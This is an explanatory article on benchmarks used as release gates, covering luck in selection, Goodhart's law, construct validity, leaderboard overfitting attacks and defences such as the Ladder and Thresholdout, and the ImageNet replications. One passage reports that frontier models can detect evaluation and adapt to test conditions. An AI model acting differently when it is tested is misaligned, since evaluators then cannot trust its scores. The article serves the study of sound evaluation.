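# Benchmarks as Gates for AI Models: Repeated Use, Independent Evaluators and the Step from Evidence to Release

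## What it means to use a benchmark as a gate

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It has a set of tasks, a rule for scoring the answers and, usually, a public table that ranks systems by score. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 software engineering tasks. A system passes or fails each task, and its score is the percentage it passes. Researchers cite scores as evidence of progress, companies consult them before choosing a model, and developers use them to decide which version of a model to keep.

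The Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, notes that people use the word "benchmark" for a distribution of tasks, a scoring rule, a public comparison and sometimes a threshold for a decision. A benchmark with a threshold works as a gate, which is a rule that lets a model, or a change to a model, go forward only if a measurement meets a stated condition. For example, "Release the model only if it scores above 80%" is a gate with a fixed threshold.

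A developer can also set the bar at the best score so far and keep a change only when it beats that score. This arrangement could be called a "benchmark ratchet", though the term is not established, because the recorded score can only go up. Ratchets are common in software that improves itself. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes how such systems draft a change to their own instructions, tools or code, run the changed version on a limited number of test tasks, and adopt it only if it outscores the current version. A higher score can come from a real improvement or from luck, and the record rises in both cases.

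### Selection by chance

Suppose twenty models each have a true accuracy of 50% on some kind of question, and each takes a test of 500 such questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score should be about 4.2 points above the model's true accuracy. A leaderboard would show the winner at about 54%, but the same model should score about 50% on 500 new questions.

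If the gate is set at 52%, one such model would clear it by luck about 17% of the time. With twenty models, the chance that at least one gets through is about 98%. Letting it through is a false promotion, meaning that the developer accepts a model that does better on the test but no better on the work the test stands for. A ratchet adds a second problem because the lucky 54% becomes the record. A later model with a true accuracy of 52%, which is a real improvement, will beat that record in only about one try in six. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, though their experiments did not isolate it as a cause.

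Real leaderboards are usually less extreme than this, because models differ in ability and tend to fail the same tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the effect on 14 benchmarks. They redrew tasks at random from each benchmark's pool thousands of times, ranked the models again each time, and measured how far the winner's score on the redraw exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the size of the redraws, they estimated that top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high, depending on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, two systems shared the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points.

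The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the seven may have been real improvements, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Keeping the questions secret does not help, because luck in which questions are drawn affects a private test just as much as a public one. Adding questions does help, but the error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so cutting the 4.2 points in the example to one point would take about 8,700 questions instead of 500. Fresh questions can help in much smaller numbers. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and current versions on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

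The number of attempts also distorts comparisons between developers. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated a comparison between two systems with identical true performance, with more variants tried for one than for the other. Reporting the best variant's score on the same data used to select it overstated performance by 1.5 points after three tries and by 4.0 points after fifty. Part of the gap between two published scores can therefore come from one developer having tried more variants.

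### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The twenty equal models are a mild case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms behind the law. Their formal set-up is a gate in which a decision-maker cares about a goal G, can observe only a proxy M, and admits whatever has an M at or above some cut-off.

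In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky error. The best-of-twenty case is an example in which all the variation in scores is error. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, consider a benchmark where 70% of the variation in scores reflects ability and 30% is noise. Under the usual assumptions, a model that scores ten points above the average of its rivals should then be about seven points better than they are.

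How much harm this does depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed error has only a weak effect. When very large errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers can mean a worse candidate. A scoring bug that gives full marks to a broken system is close to this case.

In the extremal variant, a proxy works in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limit. Suppose a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions. A higher score generally means a better model between 50% and 90%, but above 97% a model can gain only by reproducing the key's mistakes.

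Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as a hypothetical example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length. A developer who selects for high scores from that grader then gets longer answers of the same quality. This risk applies to any benchmark on which one model grades another's answers.

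In the adversarial variant, a party with its own aims manipulates the proxy. For example, a developer might train its model on the test questions. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination. Truong and Koyejo give another example, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on what they disclose. Scores jumped after its first release, and they attribute the jump to companies learning which indicators counted rather than becoming more open in general.

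The model itself can also game a benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set that possibility aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were too weak to do this. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, treat it as a current problem, because frontier models can detect that they are being evaluated and can adapt to test conditions without being told to.

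*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier sketch of the four variants, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection is probably right historically, but the regressional variant is still worth considering for gates because it can occur without gaming. Even an honest developer with a secret test will promote models that scored well by luck, and a rule against cheating will not prevent this.

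In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) examined whether a benchmark score tracks quality less well as people optimize for it. They used the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a benchmark for systems that answer a question and point to the sentences supporting the answer. They had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones, then compared the ratings with the leaderboard's ranking score over successive twelve-month windows of submissions. The correlation fell from moderately positive to low, and for some ratings to negative. Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, but ten real systems with five raters each is thin evidence for a trend.

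### Validity and independence

A score can measure the wrong thing even when luck and gaming have not affected it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, explains the idea with a test of "intelligence". If the test has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent; otherwise, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

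Truong and Koyejo describe two classical checks: scores should agree with other tests of the same ability, and should agree less with tests of different abilities. GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH, which consists of competition problems, are both meant to test mathematical reasoning, so models that excel on one should tend to excel on the other. The link between GSM8K and a test of everyday common sense should be weaker. A benchmark can fail these checks and still give very stable scores. For example, many language models favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list, and if the correct answers are often in those positions, scores will be too high every time. Adding questions of the same kind reduces random error but does not correct this bias.

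Contamination is also a validity problem, because the score of a model that has memorised the answers reflects memory rather than the skill the test was meant to measure. The usual advice is to get an independent test, but "independent" can refer to two different properties, and a test often has one without the other.

Statistical independence means that the test data had no influence on the model and that the developer could not tune to them. A developer can lose it without seeing the questions, through adaptive reuse, in which earlier results on a test shape the next candidates for the same test. Institutional independence means that the evaluator's funding, access, methods and right to publish do not depend on a favourable result. A university group with no ties to the developer is institutionally independent, but its evaluation is not statistically independent if it runs a public benchmark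 that was in the model's training data. A developer that keeps a sealed set of questions in-house and opens it once has statistical independence but not institutional independence, because it has an interest in a good result.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Gasser and colleagues use as a warning, shows that an outside authority helps little when the test is predictable. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when an emissions test was under way and changed the car's performance during the test. The company could tune its cars to the regulator's test even though the regulator had no stake in Volkswagen's success.

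Truong and Koyejo formalise the same problem. If an evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks and rewards the total score, the developer's best response is to maximise performance on those tasks alone, because nothing else affects the reward. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a pool that the developer cannot guess, the best response is to train broadly. This works cleanly only once, because a single task gives a very noisy score, so evaluators want to use more, and with each round of published tasks the developer learns more about what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and Koyejo's main remedy is for the evaluator to keep correcting the gaps in its coverage, so that what the developer learns doesn't help it specialise.

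### Compass and certificate

Koyejo argues that much of the disagreement over benchmarks comes from people using the same score in two ways. Used as a compass, a benchmark shows which of two models is better. Used as a certificate, it shows whether a model is good enough for some purpose. A compass only has to rank the models correctly, so it still works if every score is several points too high, but a certificate requires the scores themselves to be accurate.

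In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven distinguished formative from summative evaluation in an essay also published in German as *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*. Formative evaluation is done during development to improve the product. Summative evaluation comes at or near the end and judges whether the product works. Scriven was responding to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who had argued that evaluation contributes more while a school course can still be changed than once it is on the market. Using a benchmark to guide everyday development is formative evaluation, while using it to certify a model is the most demanding form of summative evaluation.

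The two roles also differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. A team that misreads a development score wastes a training run pursuing a gain that was not real. When an unready system clears a release bar, the harm usually falls on users who had no part in the measurement. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before deciding, but a regulator often cannot, and developers will optimise against whatever bar it writes into the rule.

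Koyejo calls the typical failure "migration", in which someone takes a number produced for one use and applies it to another without new evidence. The twenty equal models show why new evidence is necessary. Using the test as a compass to choose a model did no damage, because all twenty were equally good, but using the same score as a certificate that the winner exceeds 52% leads to a false claim.

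A benchmark that works as a gate can also fail as a way to compare models. A safety test that every candidate passes may be a sound minimum requirement, but it doesn't help a developer choose among the candidates.

A benchmark used as a compass needs evidence that its ranking holds on new questions and that no developer trained for the test much harder than the others. If it is used as a certificate, there must be evidence that the score predicts behaviour where people will use the system. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a model that scores 95% on textbook medical questions but may still do poorly with the noisy and ambiguous information of a clinic. Certificates this strong exist in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices, but Koyejo considers them mostly an unsolved problem for general-purpose AI systems.

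Inside an AI company, the people who build a model also run the gate, often with the same benchmark that steered development, but they read the result as a pass or a fail. Anyone relying on such a gate has to ask whether the score still measures anything after the builders have selected for it, and who did the measuring and what they stood to lose from a bad result. They also have to ask what anyone may decide based on the score, a limit that some proposals write down as a "claim ceiling". A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another.

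## Competition leaderboards: what repeated use does to a test set

In a machine learning competition, hundreds of teams try to predict the same hidden answers. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, lets each team submit predictions many times and shows a public leaderboard with every team's best score so far. Kaggle calculates the public scores on one part of the test data and holds back the rest until the competition closes, then uses it once to decide the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) mentions numerous forum posts from competitors whose public scores were higher than their final ones.

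The public part of the data is a holdout, meaning test data that competitors cannot train on. A team that changes its model because of a score is reusing the holdout adaptively and may overfit, meaning that its model fits the particular test questions better than it fits the task. The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis. Most of its examples come from competitions, but Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, notes that a company runs the same risk when it checks every change to a system against an internal benchmark before deployment.

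### Fixed and adaptive submissions

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and developers finish all their models before anyone sees a score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, puts the chance that one model's score is off by more than ε at no more than 2exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of questions. With k models, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance to 5% gives

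ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n).

The error is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.4 points for 2,500 models and 3.0 points for a million. It grows roughly as √(log k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of test examples, so testing many more models adds very little error.

The calculation needs a list of models that does not depend on the test. If developers adapt to their scores, the list has to include every model they might have built. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, represent these possibilities as a tree. The first model can get any of 10,001 scores, and each score may lead to a different second model, which can again get any of 10,001 scores. After k rounds the tree has about (n + 1)^k branches. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them gives an error bound of order √(k log n / n), which grows with √k rather than √(log k). For 2,500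 submissions the bound is more than 100 points, so it provides no guarantee.

### The majority-vote attack

A limit that large could simply mean that the proof is weak. Blum and Hardt showed that the danger is real by describing an attack that works without any knowledge of the subject. With 2,500 submissions to the test above, one version goes as follows:

1. Write 2,500 sets of answers by tossing a coin for every question.
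2. Submit each set and note its score.
3. Keep a set if it scored above 50%. Otherwise invert it, so that every yes becomes a no and every no a yes.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the 2,500 sets now give, and submit the result.

A set of coin tosses scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. After step 3 the average score is about 50.4%, because the attacker has turned every set that scored below 50% into one that scores above it. On any question, about 1,260 of the 2,500 votes should therefore be right, with a standard deviation of 25. The majority is wrong only when fewer than 1,250 votes are right. That threshold is 0.4 standard deviations below the average, so this happens about 35% of the time. The final submission therefore scores about 65% on the test, but it still scores 50% on new questions because its answers to them are coin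 tosses.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sets instead of inverting them, and would give about 61%. The inversion comes from the code in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017). The paper also proves that the gain is of order √(k/n).

The attack is barely adaptive, because only its last submission uses the feedback. The first 2,500 submissions do not depend on any score, so the limit for fixed submissions applies to them, and their scores are probably all within 2.4 points of the truth. The last submission's score is off by about 15 points. The table compares the limit with the last submission's error for different numbers of submissions to a test of 10,000 questions.

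| Submissions | Error limit if all are fixed in advance (95% confidence) | Gain of the final vote over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 2,500 | 2.4 points | 15.5 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 28.8 points |

Kaggle tried to prevent overfitting by limiting how often teams could submit and by rounding scores to five decimal places. Limiting submissions reduces the gain, but the rounding has almost no effect because the attack still works when each score is off by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions. For 10,000 questions, that is one percentage point. Kaggle's rounding would matter only on a test with more than ten billion questions.

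### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish fewer scores. Their algorithm, the Ladder, relies on the fact that a leaderboard only has to show the best result so far and doesn't need an accurate figure for every failed attempt. The organiser picks a margin, such as one point, and then handles each submission like this:

1. Score the submission on the hidden answers without showing the result to anyone.
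2. If the score beats the published record by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publish it as the new record.
3. If it does not, publish the old record again.

A competitor whose submission fails learns only that it failed. The majority-vote attack requires knowing which sets of coin tosses scored slightly above 50%, and the Ladder hides nearly all of those results.

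Blum and Hardt make this precise by counting how much information a competitor can receive. An ordinary leaderboard with 10,000 questions can return 10,001 different scores, so 2,500 submissions can reveal up to about 33,000 bits, while the answer key is only 10,000 bits long. Under the Ladder with a five-point margin, the record can rise only about 20 times between 0% and 100%. The timing and values of those rises determine everything the competitor saw, and by Blum and Hardt's count, recording them takes fewer than 400 bits. This makes the tree of possible models small enough for Hoeffding's inequality to be useful again.

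With a suitable margin, the published record stays within an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best submission's true accuracy, whatever the competitors do. This guarantee is weak for a small test. For 10,000 questions, 2,500 submissions and a five-point margin, the proof allows an error of about 17 points, slightly more than the attack gains against an ordinary leaderboard. But the limit grows very slowly with the number of submissions. After a million, it is still only about 19 points, while the attack on an ordinary leaderboard would have recovered nearly the whole answer key.

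The margin is hard to choose, since a wide one hides real improvements and a narrow one reveals more about the test set. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the margin from the data. It publishes a score only if the gain over the current best exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They describe this rule as mainly heuristic. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, 2016) adapts the idea to other performance metrics and to competitions with little data.

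Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against the majority-vote attack, using 4,000 labels for the leaderboard and 8,000 for an independent check. Kaggle's method produced a strongly biased score, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce among that many random submissions. They also reran a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking nearly matched Kaggle's, with only a few swaps in the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to an accurate leaderboard, but not that it would correct one distorted by overfitting.

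A more careful attacker can still extract information from the Ladder. Random answers soon stop beating the record, but Hardt's 2017 paper describes a way around this for an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions. The attacker gets some of these wrong on purpose at first and corrects them gradually, so that each new set of random answers has a chance to set a record. Hardt's Shaky Ladder counters this by adding random noise to the comparison and to the published score. With n test questions, its error shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many questions instead of eight. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, or three percentage points on a test of 10,000 questions, neutralised most of the majority-vote attack.

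The Ladder is a benchmark ratchet with a margin. Self-improving agents work in a similar way, but they get the same protection only if they also require a margin and never learn the scores of the changes they reject. Even then, the recorded score still partly reflects luck. Blum and Hardt prove that with n test examples, no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even when all k submissions are fixed in advance.

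### The reusable holdout

A leaderboard only ranks models, but an analyst may want to put many different questions to a holdout, such as whether a particular variable really predicts the outcome. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose. The analyst has full access to the training data but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm, which starts with a budget and a threshold, say 0.04. For each question it does the following:

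1. Compute the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two answers differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, return the training answer.
3. Otherwise return the holdout answer plus some noise, and subtract one from the budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

An analyst whose results hold up learns almost nothing about the holdout except that it agrees with the training data. Results count against the budget when the analyst has overfitted the training data and needs a correction.

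The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. It ensures that no single record can change the answers by much, so an analyst cannot use the answers to fit a model to particular records. The protection weakens with each answer, but it still holds when the analyst bases new questions on earlier answers.

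In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the theorem's constants are so large that answering 2,500 questions to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten corrections, would require a holdout of about 75 million records.

Dwork and colleagues showed the effect on artificial data with settings much less strict than the theorem requires. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Since nothing predicted the label, no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in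 the training data into a classifier. Over 100 runs, this classifier averaged more than 63% accuracy on both the training data and the holdout.

The holdout failed because the analyst used it both to choose the attributes and to grade the result. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which repeats an analysis on different splits of the data, would not have solved the problem.

They then gave the analyst Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04. An attribute's correlations in the two sets typically differ by only one or two hundredths, so the algorithm would usually return the training figure and reveal nothing more. The final classifier no longer overfitted the holdout, and its reported accuracy was within about four points of its true accuracy. A second experiment tested whether the algorithm prevented overfitting only by hiding everything. In it, 20 of the attributes had a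 weak but real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

### Why ordinary use does less damage, and when it may not

Competitors do not normally submit random guesses, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Researchers have proposed several reasons why there is less overfitting in practice than in the worst case.

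One is that many tests have more than two possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of answers that remain plausible. They tried to overfit to ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories. With 5,000 submissions, their best attack gained about 3 points, whereas the keep-or-invert attack would gain about 10 on 50,000 yes/no questions. The ImageNet attack also relied on a good existing model to narrow down the likely labels, so a researcher would be unlikely to carry it out by accident. But extra categories only slow an attacker down. Acharya (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found efficient attacks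 that overfit about as much as the theory permits.

Hardt and Recht add that real models resemble each other. A weaker model seldom answers correctly a question that a stronger one gets wrong, so the tree of models that developers build is much smaller than the tree of all possible models. The same reasoning suggests a way to check a particular model. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts a proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure how much information it takes to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test. If 100 bits are enough, the model belongs to a list of at most 2^100 models, and its score on 10,000 questions should be within about six percentage points of its true accuracy.

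Blum and Hardt's own explanation is that researchers may be running the Ladder without knowing it. If they respond only when a submission is well above the previous best, small random differences never influence what they build next. This requires a single measure of "best". *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines what happens when a benchmark reports several scores.

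Ranking models by more criteria gives more feedback, because a model has more ways to be the best so far. Suppose three models take a test with two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. If they arrive in that order and the organiser ranks them by average error, only the second beats an existing record. If users may weight the tasks as they like, the third is also the best so far under some weighting, so the leaderboard shows its result too.

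Allouah and Duchi prove that for any fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for a given accuracy still grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a large enough multiple of log k, the size needed grows with √k, as it would if every adaptive question had to be answered accurately. When k is 2,500, its natural logarithm is only about 8, but the theorem does not include a value for the multiple.

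Coin tosses don't work against a benchmark for language models, where answers may be whole paragraphs, so Allouah and Duchi attacked with routers, which send each prompt to one of two existing language models chosen at random. They submitted thousands of routers and used the feedback to build a final one by majority vote. They compared two kinds of feedback on four benchmarks with five to ten criteria. One revealed an overall score only when it set a new record. The other revealed the task-by-task results of any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task.

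With overall scores alone, the final router ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. With task-by-task results, the figure was 95%. The difference was largest on HELM Lite, where the rate rose from under 1% to 99%. These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, their results weaken the argument that a modern benchmark with many sub-scores is safe because older single-score leaderboards held up well.

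### What the guarantees assume

The Ladder and Thresholdout limit the gap between a model's score on the test and its expected score on new items. The standard theorems assume that the new items come from the same population as the test and that each test item is drawn independently from it. Fifty questions about one document may carry much less information than fifty questions about fifty documents, in which case the true error will be larger than the formulas suggest. The formulas also don't cover a change of population, such as the step from textbook questions to real work.

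The theorems also take the scoring rule as given. If the answer key contains mistakes, the Ladder accurately tracks a score that includes them, so protecting a test from reuse does not improve its construct validity.

Finally, the leaderboard has to be the developer's only source of information about the answers. Contamination violates this condition before the first submission. Detailed feedback can violate it too, since on a yes/no test, one report that marks every question right or wrong reveals every answer. A team with multiple accounts can also combine what it learns from each. As an alternative to banning multiple accounts, Blum and Hardt propose running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

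A company that owns its benchmark can usually see every raw score and every failed item. To get the benefit of the Ladder, it would have to keep both from the people who build the model.

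## ImageNet and CIFAR-10: what new test sets showed

Image researchers worked for years without a Ladder or any other protection against test-set reuse. They downloaded the test images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories such as ships and cats, and scored every new model on them. Many also tuned their models' settings directly on the test images, a practice that *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes as common. Under the worst-case bounds, most of the reported progress could be overfitting.

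Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test set for each benchmark that no existing model could have been tuned to. They went back to the original sources and repeated the original selection as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they selected 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, matched the keywords behind each category, and had two graduate students do the original labellers' job. For ImageNet, they selected 10,000 photos uploaded to Flickr in about the same period, after at least ten paid crowdworkers had judged whether each photo showed the object in question.

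They then ran a decade's worth of models on the new images. Every model lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. When an answer counts as right if the correct category is among the model's five best guesses, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, as these examples show.

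| Benchmark | Model | Old test | New test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

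The old tests still ranked models well, but their scores were a poor guide to accuracy on new photos. The rankings were less reliable among the top models, where PNASNet's lead of 0.4 points over NASNet-A disappeared. Developers who use a benchmark as a gate often have to choose between candidates that close, so it helps them little to know that ResNet-152 still beat AlexNet, which was 22 points behind it.

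### Why the scores fell

Recht and colleagues divide the fall in a model's score into three parts:

old score − new score = overfitting to the old test + difference between the two populations of images + sampling error.

With 10,000 images, the sampling error is at most about one point. The other two parts of the fall are impossible to separate for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared models. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test, so they should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones if overfitting caused the fall, but they lost less. Each one-point gain on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test.

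Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. As evidence, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr photos, choosing photos by selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who said a photo showed the object. On the main new test set, which matched the old one's selection frequencies, scores were 11.8 points lower on average than on the old one. Scores were 3.2 points lower on the set limited to photos with a selection frequency of at least 70%, and 2.1 points higher on the set made up of the ten most-selected photos in each category. The team had removed wrongly labelled photos from all three sets, so the choice of which correctly labelled photos to include changed scores by about 14 points.

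Harder images can also explain why later models lost less. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Raising μ shifts every classifier by the same amount inside the brackets, but this lowers accuracy by fewer points near 100% than in the middle of the scale. The CIFAR-10 results fit this closely, since the falls from 98.4% to 95.5% and from 85.6% to 73.1% both correspond to a shift of about 0.45. Uniformly harder images would therefore produce the slope of 1.7, so the slope does not show that later models are more robust to new data. Growing overfitting would appear as a larger shift for the best models.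 On ImageNet the shift is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet, a difference equivalent to about one and a half percentage points of accuracy, which is roughly the size of the sampling error.

This comparison cannot detect overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new test set by the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that detecting such overfitting would probably require new test images from exactly the same population as the old ones.

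Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the replication process had itself made the new images harder. Only about ten crowdworkers judged each photo, so its selection frequency, the share who said it matched its label, was a noisy estimate. The Flickr pool also contained many unclear photos, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. A Flickr photo's score of 75% was therefore more likely to be too high by chance than the same score for an ImageNet photo.

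Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will come up heads each time, and only more flips can distinguish them from the rigged ones. The same regression to the mean makes a lucky leaderboard winner score lower on new questions.

Researchers measured the bias by asking 40 new crowdworkers to judge each photo. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old ImageNet photos and 80.7% for the replacements, although the replacements had scored slightly higher in the original data. The researchers also reran the matching on the original data with five judgements per photo instead of ten. The fall in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the judgements was the cause.

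After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 points remained unexplained. This estimate depends on a statistical model of the true selection frequencies, and a simpler correction left 4.6 points. The correction also lowered the ImageNet slope to 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer had a clear advantage, though there was still no sign of diminishing returns. The remaining points could come from overfitting, other differences between the photos, or crowdworkers who accept nearly everything, but Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these causes.

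### The Kaggle competitions

Kaggle's competitions avoid much of this problem. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that the data for the final ranking came from the same distribution as the public part. In 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting, pointing to individual competitions and to discussions on Kaggle's blog and forums.

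Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) tested that belief in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They compared the public and final rankings of each competition and found little substantial overfitting across many kinds of data and model. Competitors are probably more likely to write about a score that fell sharply than about one that held up, which would explain why the forums gave a different impression.

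The finding describes competitions in general and allows for exceptions. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites it only for classification competitions, reporting no significant adaptive overfitting there. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found this kind of overfitting in about 40% of automated searches for good model settings. It was usually mild, but some searches ended with settings that performed worse on new data than the defaults.

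### Why overfitting stayed small

Hardt and Recht argue that real models resemble each other. The networks in the CIFAR-10 replication shared many errors, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proves that the error bounds improve when models agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 10,000 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, luck typically separates their scores by about 0.57 points. If exactly one model is right on 5% of the questions, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest, the typical gap falls to 0.22 points, so choosing the higher-scoring model selects less for luck.

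Arora and Zhang's proposal suggests another reason: successful models have short descriptions. A researcher might look at hundreds of scores but often ends up with a short recipe, such as a type of network, a training method and a schedule. Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* with AI research agents, which are easier to study than people because each new agent starts with no memory of earlier work.

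All the agents ran on Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. On each of eight datasets, one agent spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model and saw the model's score on a validation set (data kept for comparing models) after every round. A second agent summarised each record-setting strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent, given only this summary and the training data, matched or beat the first agent's result, within a 5% margin, for 38 of 41 strategies. With an empty summary, it reached only the level of the first agent's first attempt, so the improvement came from the information in the summaries.

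The experiment is more reassuring than the theorem behind it. The theorem guarantees only that the validation score of a model built from a 32-token summary is within about 20 percentage points of its true accuracy, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples.

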